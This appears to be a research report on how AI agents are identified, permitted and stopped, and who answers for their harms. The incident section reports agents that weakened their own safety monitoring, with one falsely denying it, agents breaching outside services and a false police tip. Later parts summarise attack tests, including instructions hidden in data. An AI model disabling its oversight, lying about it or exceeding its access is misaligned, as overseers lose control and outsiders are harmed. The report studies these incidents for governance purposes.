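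OpenAI discussed the wiki publicly only after Reuters had reported it. Satter, a Reuters reporter, wrote that OpenAI officials had learned of it weeks earlier and kept quiet while executives dealt with the Hugging Face incident. If Willison's guess about 22 June is right, someone at the company knew in June, which would make the delay more than two months. Only OpenAI's internal records could confirm the date.

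On 9 September Senator Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the wiki and the METR investigation (Blumenthal, 2026). He put the number of posts at nearly 20,000 and asked OpenAI to list every website its agents had used, to explain how it had missed the posts, and to say when it had found out about them. He also asked whether OpenAI had refused METR and Redwood any information, and why it had given them data for such a short period. He wanted answers by 24 September.

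According to METR's report, the agreed dates covered about two and a half weeks, not the single week mentioned in the letter, though the team actually read close to a week's worth. The start date of 26 June left out nearly all the posts on the wiki. OpenAI said it chose that date because of events on one of its internal systems, and nothing in METR's account suggests that it meant to keep investigators from seeing the wiki. Even so, the investigators saw the period that OpenAI considered relevant, and outsiders then found important activity just before it.

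Blumenthal also asked what OpenAI had done to assess how changes to the way its new model reasons might affect the company's records. OpenAI had released the model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September and described it as harder to monitor than its predecessors. Blumenthal cited safety researchers who feared that the changes could make it difficult to repeat the kind of study METR had done.

Republican senator Josh Hawley opened a separate inquiry the same day, with 16 questions and a deadline of 1 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) quotes his complaint that OpenAI "redacted many important details" about the main model. This does not necessarily contradict METR, because details of how OpenAI trained the model could be unimportant to METR's seven questions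 and still matter to a senator who wants to know whether OpenAI was reckless.

OpenAI did not immediately comment to Reuters. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson, Nate Evans, responding to Hawley and to Senator Chris Van Hollen, who wanted federal agencies to have access to information about OpenAI's models. Evans said OpenAI had conducted an extensive investigation and published a detailed report. In the quoted statement, he does not mention the wiki or METR's access. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply to Blumenthal.

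Volunteers meanwhile kept searching, and one group had found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a school chemistry class, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Many of these finds were a few posts, and much of the evidence lacked independent confirmation. The volunteers could read what the agents had written but usually could not tell who was running them. By then OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki and was promising a framework for disclosing similar events.

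Some of the evidence came from records created without AI agents in mind. Fortune (2026) reports that a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University showed agents requesting one news page tens of thousands of times. Those requests put the agents' queries, and one person's access key, into a log that anyone could see. Public logs let outsiders investigate without asking permission, but this one also exposed the key of someone who had no part in the incident.

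At a Senate hearing on 30 September, METR's president, Chris Painter, asked companies and the government to publish more about such incidents (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). He also told senators that agents now act too fast and too often for people to supervise them in detail, so companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

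### Three shorter cases

Three incidents that came to light in the autumn can be roughly compared by how long the people affected had to wait and who noticed.

In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's November report, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had begun to review its agents' internet activity during training and testing. Cumhuriyet's *OpenAI, yapay zekanın güvenlik sınırlarını aşmasının ardından bilgilendiriyor* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that it was notifying affected organisations, including governments and universities, and giving them technical information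 for their own investigations. The Medicare notification fits that description, although the reported statement does not name the portal.

In July Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published on 9 October, described the case and called the overall impact of this and similar actions minimal, but Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Fortune reported that month that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

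On 20 October OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, the company thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

| Case | Time until the affected party knew | Who noticed |
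|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | About three months | Apparently OpenAI, in its later review |
| Tip to Philadelphia police | About two months | Anthropic |
| Weakened monitoring | Not stated; OpenAI calls the cases recent | OpenAI, the only party affected |

The Philadelphia police had the tip from the start, but it ended up as spam, and they could not have known from it that an AI model had written it. Anthropic had the record that explained the tip but did not act on it for two months. Each side held evidence that looked harmless or went unread. An agent identifier on the submission, of the kind Chan and colleagues propose, could have let the police ask Anthropic about it in July, but only if they had opened the message.

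Hugging Face, by contrast, detected its intrusion within days without the operator's help. It is a technology company with its own monitoring and AI tools, and thousands of actions in a weekend are easier to notice than one message on a website. How quickly these incidents were detected seems to have depended at least as much on who was watching and how noticeable the event was as on where the records were.

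No outside service could have noticed the weakened monitoring, because the agents were acting on OpenAI's own controls. The public has only OpenAI's description of what happened. The false denial also shows why an investigator should not rely on an agent's own account, even when the operator is candid.

### How much weight the cases can bear

In each of these incidents, the operator held the only full record. The operator was OpenAI in all but one, and most of the agents were in training or testing, not working for customers. There is no similar incident in which an outside body also held the full log, so nobody can tell from these cases whether such a body would have found the problem sooner. The wiki gives some reason to doubt it, because its pages were public and more than three months still passed between the first posts and the public reports.

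The cases are also the ones that somebody found and made public, which can distort any count of who notices what. Suppose, with invented figures, that agents cause 200 incidents in a year. Half leave traces on public websites and half stay within the operators' own systems. Outsiders notice 30 of the public ones, and operators disclose one in ten of all the rest. The public would then hear of:

- 37 incidents on public websites, made up of the 30 that outsiders noticed and 7 of the remaining 70
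- 10 of the 100 internal incidents, for a total of 47

Outsiders would have noticed 64% of the publicly known incidents but only 15% of all incidents, so someone who counted news reports would greatly overestimate how well outside scrutiny works. Conversely, if one company reviews its past records and publishes everything it finds, while others never review theirs, operators as a group will seem better at catching their own agents than they are, and the most open company will seem to have the worst agents.

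A few cases can still disprove a general claim. OpenAI's alerts of 27 June and 5 July show that an operator with a full record and skilled staff can miss what the record means. Hugging Face's disclosure of 16 July shows that a service can document an intrusion in detail without being able to name anyone responsible. The METR investigation shows that a willing operator can give outsiders a nearly complete record within three weeks. It doesn't show what would happen with an unwilling operator, because the investigators had no power to require access.

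A fair test would compare similar incidents at operators that had sent their logs to an outside keeper in advance and operators that had not. All the operators would have to report every incident, or those that stayed silent would seem to have behaved well. Until operators keep records in both ways, the closest substitute is evidence from older systems in which governments and industries have tried each arrangement for decades.

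## Who should be able to grant, narrow and withdraw an agent's permissions?

A perfect log would show that the purchasing agent spent €46,400 under a permission limited to €5,000 per order, but it could not have stopped the payment. To prevent such a payment, a system outside the agent has to compare each request with the permission and refuse any that exceeds it. How well that works depends on who issues the permission, who checks it and how quickly someone can withdraw it.

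### How a token carries a permission

With OAuth, the head of procurement logs in to an authorisation server, which the furniture maker runs or rents, and approves what the agent may do. The server then issues a signed token for the agent to show the supplier or the bank, so the head of procurement doesn't have to give the agent a password.

The supplier's system verifies the signature, so the agent can't write its own token. It also checks that the token has not expired, that the server issued it for use with this supplier, and that the request falls within the token's scope, the list of what it permits. If the scope were "order timber, up to €5,000 per order", the system would refuse an order for €46,400, whether the buyer or the agent had made the mistake. The order for 2,000 boards went through, so the limit must have existed only in the furniture maker's records, where neither the supplier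 nor the bank could check it.

Putting the limit in the token also affects who is liable for a mistake. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) discusses the doctrine of apparent authority, under which a company can be responsible for acts that a reasonable outsider would think it had authorised. A supplier that had received the €5,000 limit could hardly argue that an order that exceeded it looked authorised. The paper also cites the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 US states have adopted. Under the Act, if two parties agree on a security procedure and one skips it, the other may be able to avoid the consequences of an error the procedure would have caught.

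OAuth was designed for simpler cases than this. *AI Identity* (2026) notes that OAuth assumes a person who is present to consent and a single hand-over from one program to one service. Companies that apply OAuth unchanged to agents let the agent reuse the person's own token or give it a fixed key with broad powers. Either way, the bank can't tell what a particular person authorised this agent to do.

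South and colleagues propose three linked tokens to fix this. The first identifies the user and the second identifies the agent. The user signs the third, which delegates authority to the agent with a scope and an expiry time. A service that checks all three can verify that it is dealing with an agent, which user the agent acts for and what the agent may do.

Someone still has to define what an agent may do. South and colleagues distinguish limits on tasks, such as drafting a financial report, from limits on resources, such as particular files, accounts or websites. They would base permissions on resources, because ordinary software can enforce a list of accounts exactly, while a phrase like "sensitive data" is open to interpretation. A language model could turn a plain-English instruction into a list of permitted resources for the user to correct and approve. But the model may misinterpret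 the instruction, and users who face too many approval requests start granting them without reading.

### Authority should shrink at each hand-over

The purchasing agent may pass on the search for a haulier, but not the authority to pay. Suppose the logistics firm's agent then asks a haulier's booking agent which lorries are free. The permissions could look like this:

| | Purchasing agent | Logistics firm's agent | Haulier's agent |
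|---|---|---|---|
| Authority comes from | Head of procurement | Purchasing agent | Logistics firm's agent |
| Permitted actions | Order from three suppliers, pay from one account, seek haulage quotes | Collect haulage quotes for one load | Check for free lorries on one route |
| Spending limit | €5,000 per order | €0 | €0 |
| May delegate | Haulage searches | Lorry checks | Nothing |
| Expiry | 31 December | 6 p.m. today | 5 p.m. today |

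No permission allows more actions or lasts longer than the one it came from. A criminal who took over the haulier's agent could use its permission to ask about lorries until 5 p.m., but not to reach the furniture maker's bank account.

Services need a way to check the whole chain of delegation. In *SentinelAgent* (2026), each token contains the hash of the token before it, the chain must start with a human user, and the recipient of one token must be the sender of the next. *AgentCap* (2026) checks each token from last to first, confirming that the signature is valid and that the permission has not grown or been withdrawn. Its rules also limit which types of agent may delegate to which, and how long a chain may be.

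These are proposals, and *AI Identity* finds no production-ready standard that lets every service in a delegation chain trace the authority back to a person. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) proposes standard fields for agent identities and delegation chains in OpenID Connect, a widely used login system built on OAuth.

Companies also describe permissions differently. In an example from South and colleagues, a project-management agent tells an accounting agent its limits in plain English. The accounting agent replies with a precise version, such as read-only access to two columns of a dataset, and the user or the first agent approves it. The accounting agent's side may then have to enforce the limits, which South and colleagues recognise as a critical point of failure.

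Even a well-enforced chain won't catch every misuse. Ten orders of 200 boards at €4,640 each would also cost €46,400, but each would be within the per-order limit. Only the monthly limit of €20,000 would catch them.

### One issuer, several issuers or the user's own credentials

A single authorisation server could enforce the monthly limit. If the agent needed a new token for each order, the server would refuse the fifth because that order would bring the total to €23,200. The server would also give the finance director one place to withdraw the agent's authority. But an intruder who took over the server could grant any permission to any agent.

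The main alternatives are federated issuers, where each organisation vouches for its own agents and trusts its partners to vouch for theirs, and credentials that users hold and present themselves.

| | One authorisation server | Federated issuers | User-held credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can follow an agent between services | The server's operator | Each issuer, for its own agents | No single provider |
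| What a thief can do with one signing key | Grant permissions to every agent the server covers | Create false agents for one organisation | Grant permissions in one user's name |
| How services learn of a withdrawal | They ask the server | Partners pass on the news | They check a status list |

South and colleagues start with a central login provider because the software already exists and handles renewal and withdrawal. They warn that a provider such as Google or Facebook could track which services each agent uses. User-held credentials avoid this tracking and can disclose only the facts a service needs, but renewal and withdrawal take more work to build. They expect hybrids to be the most practical. They work through use cases but don't test any software. Their design depends on the login provider being honest, services enforcing the limits, and users noticing mistakes in the translated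 rules. They also suggest that model providers could run the login service, which would be convenient but would give the company that already sees most of an agent's text control over its permissions too.

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, by Nguyen and Husain, describes a federated design and reports experiments on it. Each organisation issues certificates to its own agents, and partners exchange only the public keys needed to check those certificates. Someone who stole the logistics firm's signing key could create false logistics agents, but not a false purchasing agent for the furniture maker. The design also checks whether an agent is running its approved model, tools and instructions, and applies rules to each database call.

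Nguyen and Husain tested 14 kinds of attack on five models. With no defences, 43% of attacks were stopped, usually because the model refused to help. With every check switched on, 84% were stopped, and harmless tasks succeeded about as often as before. Some of the results behind these totals were inferred from the design, but the 11 attacks tested at every stage show a similar rise, from 40% to 80%. In one attack, an agent at one organisation told another organisation's agent to change its own records. A rule against such changes raised the share of these attacks stopped from 16% to 71%. About half of the attacks that hid instructions in data still succeeded, because none of the checks deals with them.

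These results provide little evidence about how well separate organisations could manage permissions together, because the whole simulation ran as one program and a single monitor saw every request. Nguyen and Husain therefore did not need delegation tokens and did not build them. Each organisation would keep its own list of withdrawn identities, but the experiments did not test how quickly partners would learn of a change. The design also depends on each organisation's computers reporting truthfully what its agents are running.

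Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, give the agent's owner direct control. The owner signs a credential that allows the agent to do something between two dates. A blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain, stores the agent's identifier and any withdrawals. A program on the ledger carries out a transaction only if four conditions hold:

- The ledger names this person as the agent's owner.
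- The owner has delegated this action to the agent.
- The current time is between the two dates.
- The owner has not withdrawn the delegation.

The paper proves that the program enforces these conditions if fewer than a third of the ledger's computers are faulty or dishonest. It illustrates the proof with an invented trading agent, but nobody has built the system. Ramil and colleagues also concede that the system can show who is liable but can't make them pay, except from any money they locked up in advance. The timber supplier would gain little from the scheme because it already knows which company it is selling to, but strangers dealing with each other would find it more useful.

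### How long a withdrawn permission keeps working

Suppose the finance director notices something odd and withdraws the purchasing agent's permission. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines how a program asks an authorisation server to cancel a token. Its final draft says that cancellation takes effect immediately, but that it may reach some servers later than others. A supplier that checks only the token's signature and expiry time won't detect the cancellation at all, and will accept the token until it expires.

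If a token lasts 60 minutes and permission is withdrawn at a random moment in that hour, the token remains usable for another 30 minutes on average and 60 at worst. For any lifetime L, the average is L/2 and the worst case is L.

*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) compares two ways to shorten the delay in withdrawing permissions. Services can check with the issuer before each action, which slows every transaction slightly but is acceptable in most cases, according to the paper. Or the issuer can make tokens last only about five minutes, so that a withdrawn token keeps working for 2.5 minutes on average. The agent would then have to renew its token twelve times an hour, and an outage of more than five minutes at the issuer would stop it. Both methods withdraw permissions faster but make everyone in a distributed system more dependent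 on the issuer.

Delegation chains can make the delay much longer. Suppose the purchasing agent receives a 60-minute token just before the withdrawal. In the token's last minute, the agent issues a new 60-minute token to the logistics firm's agent, which later issues one to the haulier's agent in the same way. The haulier's agent could still be acting on the furniture maker's authority nearly three hours after the withdrawal. If no token may outlast the one it came from, the delay is again at most 60 minutes.

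Services also cache the results of checks, meaning that they store and reuse them. If a service stores a "valid" result for ten minutes, it may accept a token for up to ten minutes after the token has expired or the issuer has cancelled it.

| Arrangement | Average delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| Service checks with the issuer every time | Close to zero | Close to zero |
| Service checks with the issuer but stores the answer for 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
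| 5-minute token, no check with the issuer | 2.5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 60-minute token, no check with the issuer | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| The same, with a fresh 60-minute token at each of two hand-overs | Depends on when the agents delegate | 180 minutes |
| The same, and the service stores its last check for 10 minutes | Depends on when the agents delegate | 190 minutes |

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, suggest planning for the number of actions an agent could take before a withdrawal of its permissions takes effect. This is the agent's rate of action multiplied by the sum of the token's lifetime and the time news of the withdrawal takes to spread. An agent that places one €5,000 order a minute, with a 60-minute token and a five-minute delay in spreading the news, could place 65 orders worth €325,000 in total. With five-minute tokens, it could place ten, worth €50,000.

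Withdrawing a permission through a ledger also takes time. In the example from Ramil and colleagues, a withdrawal becomes final after about 20 blocks, or four minutes. Trades above $10,000 therefore wait 64 blocks, about 13 minutes, before they go through. The owner has to withdraw the permission within the first 44 blocks, just under nine minutes, to be sure of stopping a trade. Smaller trades skip the wait, so an agent could avoid it by splitting a $50,000 trade into six smaller ones.

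Some designs try to limit what agents can do while a withdrawal is still spreading. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes credentials that depend on a regular signal from the agent above. If the signal stops, every agent below that one soon loses its authority. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) separates the authority an agent has received from the part it can currently use, so a system could restrict agents further down the chain before their credentials expire.

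### What should stop when a permission ends?

The logistics firm's agent may also arrange deliveries for the furniture maker's sales department. If the company withdraws only the purchasing agent's delegation, the sales deliveries should continue. Liu and colleagues define which agents should lose their authority by treating delegations as links in a network. An agent keeps its authority as long as at least one unbroken chain of delegations connects it to a trusted starting point. When someone withdraws link e from network G, the agents that should stop are:

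reach(G) − reach(G without e)

Reach here means all the agents connected to a starting point. Liu and colleagues replayed 1,960 withdrawals in test workflows to compare this rule with two simpler ones. Cutting off everything below the withdrawn link wrongly stopped all 320 shared agents that still had authority from another source. In all 880 cases where the loss of authority crossed a boundary between organisations, cutting off only agents within the same organisation missed at least one agent that should have been stopped. Their own rule made no mistakes, but the test used that rule to define the right answers, so the simpler rules' failures are more informative. The researchers designed the workflows, so these rates may not apply to commercial systems.

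Another problem is that simultaneous withdrawals can leave an agent active by mistake. If procurement and sales both withdraw their delegations to the logistics agent, a system that checks each withdrawal separately will find both times that the agent still has authority from the other department. In random test networks, checking withdrawals separately left at least one agent active by mistake in about 21% of cases.

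Withdrawing authority also may not stop work already begun. The supplier may have the order in a queue, and the haulier may have reserved a lorry. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, show that such work can go ahead even after the operator has cancelled the task, withdrawn the token and seen the agent's program close. They require each service to install a block at the point where it would commit to an action, and to account for everything it accepted before the block was in place. If a service can't do this, the system reports the result of the withdrawal as indeterminate, however much time has passed.

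Zhu and Wang tested this on a small set of simulated tasks without real outside services. Cancelling a task, or withdrawing authority only at its source, let an already scheduled action go through. Adding a block at the service stopped it. The furniture maker therefore can't guarantee a stop by itself, even if it controls every permission, because the supplier, the bank and the haulier must also act. None of them can undo a delivery that has already happened.

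### Several people to grant, any one to stop

The furniture maker could also divide the decision to grant a permission. Suppose the agent asks for a higher spending limit that it should not get, and the head of procurement, the finance director and an officer at the bank each review the request. Each has a 0.05 chance of wrongly approving it, independently of the others. The chance of a wrongful grant depends on how many approvals the agent needs:

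- Any one: 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%
- Two: 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.725%
- All three: 0.05³ = 0.0125%

Now suppose the agent has to be stopped, and each of the three has a 0.10 chance of being unreachable. If any one of them can stop it, the stop fails only when all three are unreachable. If all three have to agree, it fails when any one of them is unreachable.

| Approvals needed | Wrongful grant | Failed stop |
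|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three | 14.3% | 0.1% |
| Two of the three | 0.725% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.0125% | 27.1% |

Using the same rule for granting permissions and stopping an agent makes one of those decisions worse. If two of three people must approve a grant but any one of them can stop the agent, the chance of a wrongful grant is 0.725% and the chance of a failed stop is 0.1%. With a single approver, the chance of a wrongful grant would be 5%, and the chance of a failed stop because that person was unreachable would be 10%. Requiring all three to approve a grant would be safer still, but it would hold up 27.1% of legitimate requests because someone was unreachable, compared with 2.8% when two approvals are enough.

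Narrowing a permission is a partial stop, so one person should be able to do it. Widening it, or restarting an agent after a stop, should need the same approvals as a new grant. Otherwise, whoever wanted the agent running could reverse the stop on their own.

Permission software also has to track how many approvals each permission needs. Under Liu and colleagues' formula, a permission stays valid as long as one source of authority remains. The formula does not cover permissions that need two approvals, which should lapse if withdrawals leave fewer than two.

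### What the asymmetric rule costs

The approvers' errors may not be independent, because all three might rely on the same summary, perhaps one that the agent wrote. Suppose the summary misleads all three on 2% of improper requests, their other errors are independent, and each person's overall error rate is still 5%. The chance of a wrongful grant then rises from 0.725% to about 2.3% if two approvals are required, and from 0.0125% to 2.0% if three are required, so the third approval adds very little. Letting one approver see the buyer's original instruction would probably help more than adding a fourth person who reads the same summary.

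People may also check less carefully when they know that others are checking. If each person's error rate rose from 5% to 20%, the chance of a wrongful grant with two approvals would be 10.4%, about twice the 5% for one careful approver. The group does worse than one careful approver once individual error rates pass about 13.5%. Prompt fatigue could push error rates that high, so it makes sense to save joint approval for unusual requests and let software handle routine ones within fixed limits.

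Giving more people a stop button also leads to more needless stops. If each of the three has a 2% chance of stopping the agent without good reason on any working day, the chance of at least one needless stop over 20 working days is about 70%, compared with 33% for one person. Some stops could also be self-interested, such as a supplier blocking orders placed with its competitors. One compromise is to let any one approver pause the agent for an hour and require a second person to extend the pause. This keeps the quick response and limits the damage from a mistaken pause, but the agent would start again if nobody else could be reached.

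Finally, joint approval can blur responsibility, as Thompson described for government decisions. The head of procurement can claim to have relied on the finance director, who relied on the bank. The company could give each approver a separate question, with procurement confirming that the company needs the boards, finance confirming the amount and the bank confirming the payee. But then only one person would check the amount, and the chance of missing an error in it would return to 5%.

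Alternatively, all three could check everything, and the permission could name one of them as its grantor. If the finance director were the grantor, they would have to explain the €46,400 to the board even though someone else had also approved it.

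## Who answers when agents run on many independent operators?

Having the finance director grant a permission is useful because the director works for a company that the supplier can sue. Other agents may have no such person behind them, depending on how they are deployed. Suppose the timber supplier ships three orders of 2,000 boards in one month, and no one pays for any of them.

| Who runs the agent | What happened | Whom the supplier can pursue | Who can switch the agent off |
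|---|---|---|---|
| A company that deals with other companies' agents | The furniture maker's agent ordered after getting a quote from the logistics firm's agent | The furniture maker, which may blame the others | Each company, for its own agent |
| An individual | A carpenter's agent ordered from a computer in the workshop | The carpenter, if anyone can find out who that is | The carpenter |
| A blockchain program with no single owner | An agent that trades timber with the program's money ordered boards to resell | Perhaps nobody | Perhaps nobody |

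The carpenter uses an open-weight model, which its developer has published for anyone to download and run. The timber trader's money is held in a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain and pays out according to fixed rules. People call all three arrangements decentralised, but each leaves the supplier with a different problem. In the first, the supplier has to work out which company is responsible. In the second, it has to find the carpenter, and in the third, it has to find out whether anyone is behind the timber trader.

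### Naming who answers in advance

Reid and colleagues sort deployments by the minimum governance that two agents share. One organisation may govern both agents, several organisations may follow common rules, or no one may have authority over both. The furniture maker chooses among these when it decides where its agent may work. It could keep the agent inside its own stock system, enter it in a timber marketplace with membership rules, or let it buy from anyone on the internet.

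Better records can help an investigator find the agent that caused a harm, but sometimes no single agent caused it. Suppose the agents of fifty workshops detect a small rise in the price of oak and all order early, which doubles the price. Each purchase is reasonable, so an investigator could blame only the whole group.

Reid and colleagues therefore suggest assigning accountability to particular roles beforehand, so that it doesn't depend entirely on finding a culprit afterwards. They mention system owners, approval authorities and control owners, who are responsible for particular safeguards. For the timber order, the roles could look like this:

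| Role | Holder | Question after the order for 2,000 boards |
|---|---|---|
| System owner | Head of procurement | Why could one typing mistake lead to a €46,400 order? |
| Approval authority for orders above €5,000 | Finance director | Did anyone ask for approval? |
| Control owner for the spending limit | IT manager | Why did the limit exist only in the company's own records? |
| System owner at the logistics firm | Operations manager | Why did the agent quote only for full lorries? |

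The board of directors could question the IT manager on the first day about who skipped a precaution, while the companies were still arguing about who caused the order. Thompson favours this narrower kind of question.

A role is only useful if its holder has the power to do the job. If the IT manager had asked for money to enforce the limit and the finance director had refused, the title would only have made the IT manager a scapegoat. Reid and colleagues similarly say that people who review agents' actions need the authority to stop an agent, withdraw its access and reverse what it has done.

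The company also has to know which agent belongs to which role-holder. Reid and colleagues describe three ways this link can be lost: agents share an account, one agent serves several people without recording who assigned each task, or the identity system never links agents to people. If the purchasing agent and a sales agent log in to the supplier's website with the same account, an action in the supplier's records could trace back to either of two system owners.

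The furniture maker can't appoint anyone at the logistics firm, so the last row of the table needs a contract or a marketplace rule. A marketplace could require every member to name a system owner. It could also use two safeguards that Reid and colleagues propose. Both agents would restate the terms before committing, and the deal would become final only after a cooling-off period. A message reading "2,000 boards, €46,400", sent to the finance director a day before the deal became final, would probably have prevented the dispute. No one can impose such rules on the open internet, and the framework includes no analysis of dealings between two private individuals' agents.

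### Reaching agents that no provider runs

In 2024, Chan and colleagues expected companies that serve models to account for a substantial share of agent activity, partly because the most capable models were available only through them. They also expected some users to download agents, or to build one from several companies' systems, none of which would seem important enough to monitor. They suggested two ways to reach these agents.

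One way is through compute providers. Running thousands of agents takes a lot of computing power, which is often cheaper to rent than to own. A provider that noticed a very large deployment could check whether it consisted of agents and, if so, ask the customer to prove that the agents carried identifiers or kept logs. This might expose a fraudster with 10,000 agents, but it would miss the carpenter, whose single agent can order €46,400 worth of oak without using an unusual amount of computing power.

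Services could also refuse agents that lack an identifier from a trusted source. This would affect the carpenter's agent wherever it ran, because it can't buy timber without a supplier. However, the agent could avoid the supplier's interface for software and use the ordinary website as a person would. Chan and colleagues consider requiring proof of human identity for high-risk actions, but note that agents might forge or steal documents. They expect many users to choose the software interface anyway because it is more convenient. That is plausible for the carpenter but not for a fraudster.

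Both proposals would give more power to companies that already have a lot of it, and could end up moving all agents to a few large operators. Chan and colleagues warn that because a handful of compute providers dominate the market, monitoring their customers would amount to monitoring much of society. Poor security at a provider could also expose the data it collected. And if banks and shops accepted only agents from certified companies, people would have to use those companies even if they logged far too much or served speakers of smaller languages badly.

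The paper does not call for immediate adoption and lists several milder options:

- Start with voluntary standards and see where they work.
- Fund free software that adds identifiers, with independent bodies to certify them, as Let's Encrypt does for websites.
- Require identifiers only for risky services, such as laboratories that handle pathogens, or only from larger businesses.
- Let agents without identifiers in, but count their absence against the user when deciding liability.

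The last option seems to suit the carpenter best. The supplier could still sell to an agent without an identifier, but the carpenter would have a weaker case for cancelling a mistaken order.

Payment companies have since built part of the service-side proposal. Reid and colleagues report that Mastercard's Agent Pay launched in Australia in January 2026. It lets cardholders authorise an agent to buy things, and the merchant and both banks can tell that an agent made the purchase. Visa and Stripe launched comparable systems around the same time. Operators can also choose to have their agents identify themselves to websites with a marker such as Web Bot Auth.

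The carpenter still has nowhere to get an identifier that strangers would trust. Commercial platforms can issue identifiers to their own agents but have no incentive to issue them to anyone else's. Reid and colleagues find that no organisation has taken on the role that Let's Encrypt plays for websites. They also note that capable agents increasingly defeat the tests websites use to tell people from software.

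Governments have put more pressure on compute providers, but for a different reason. Tom's Hardware reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the US Department of Commerce has tightened its rules on how data centres lend computing capacity to Chinese entities. Providers therefore have to pay attention to who their customers are, but the rules are not meant to reveal which of them run agents.

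### How much a rule for large providers would miss

A law could require OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to identify and log every agent that uses their closed models, which customers can use but not download. But anyone could avoid it by switching to an open-weight model, so the law's reach would depend partly on how good those models are.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures the gap between open-weight and closed models in days. He takes an open-weight model's score on an index of AI progress and finds the first date on which a publicly available closed model scored at least as high. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, while the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. A closed model had first reached 337 on 1 September, so the gap was 93 days. For Amazon's Ergo, the best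 American open-weight model, the gap was 177 days.

Other estimates of the gap are somewhat higher. Epoch AI, a research group, finds an average of four months since January 2026. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months in July, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The gap could widen again, to nine months, if Chinese developers lose access to chips and can no longer learn as much from the outputs of American models, according to an estimate reported by Tom's Hardware.

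These gaps are short compared with the years it takes to pass a law. In early September, only closed providers could offer a model as capable as Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights became public about two months later, on 4 November. The gap matters most for tasks at the limit of what AI can do, such as advanced hacking, and hardly matters for ordering timber, which a much older model could manage. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that businesses will increasingly use open models for repetitive automation, and the purchasing agent does that kind of work.

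Developers already use open-weight models heavily. In August, eight of the ten busiest models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models, had open weights, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The article summarises a report by Mozilla, a non-profit that makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models. The share is probably lower across the whole market, because OpenRouter's figures leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

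But an open-weight model often still runs on some company's machines. Kimi K3, an earlier version of the leading model, takes up about 1.56 terabytes and needs eight to 64 or more high-end AI chips, depending on the set-up. The best open model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below the top in Mozilla's comparison, a much larger gap than four months. The largest models need a data centre, but the carpenter could run a smaller one. Aaron Levie, who runs the cloud company Box, therefore exaggerates when he says in Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3* that nobody runs these models on their own devices.

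How much activity escapes the law therefore depends on whom it covers. No one has a reliable count of agents, but suppose 100 of them were divided like this:

| Where the model runs | Agents (invented figures) | Who could keep or check records | Agents covered so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the developer of a closed model | 50 | The developer | 50 |
| With a company that hosts open-weight models | 35 | The host | 85 |
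| On machines that the operator rents | 12 | The compute provider, but only for heavy use | Up to 97 |
| On the operator's own hardware | 3 | Only the services the agent deals with | – |

A law that covered only the closed developers would miss half of these 100 agents. Extending it to every company that hosts a model, whoever made the model, would cut the number missed to 15. The last three would probably include some run by the people trying hardest to hide, so those three could cause more than 3% of the harm.

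### What an entry on a public ledger establishes

Public blockchains offer a way to register agents without relying on any one company. *AAGATE* (Huang, Lambros and colleagues, 2025) describes software that an organisation can use to govern its own agents. An optional feature copies each agent's registration to a public ledger, including a risk rating and hashes of its credentials and compliance record, and also records policy changes and serious incidents there. The ledger provides evidence of those entries that is independent of the organisation.

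In this design, the software stops an agent by cutting off its network access inside the organisation's own computer system, not through the ledger. Huang and colleagues list who is responsible for each task and make an executive accountable for both the policy on ledger records and the thresholds that trigger the emergency stop.

Outsiders have power only over changes to an agent's risk rating or permissions. These changes go through a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group whose members make decisions using software on a blockchain. This could keep the organisation using the agent from quietly giving it more authority. But the requirement covers any change in permissions, so reducing the agent's spending limit might also have to wait for the group. And if the group had approved a higher limit before a costly mistake, the executive could blame its members.

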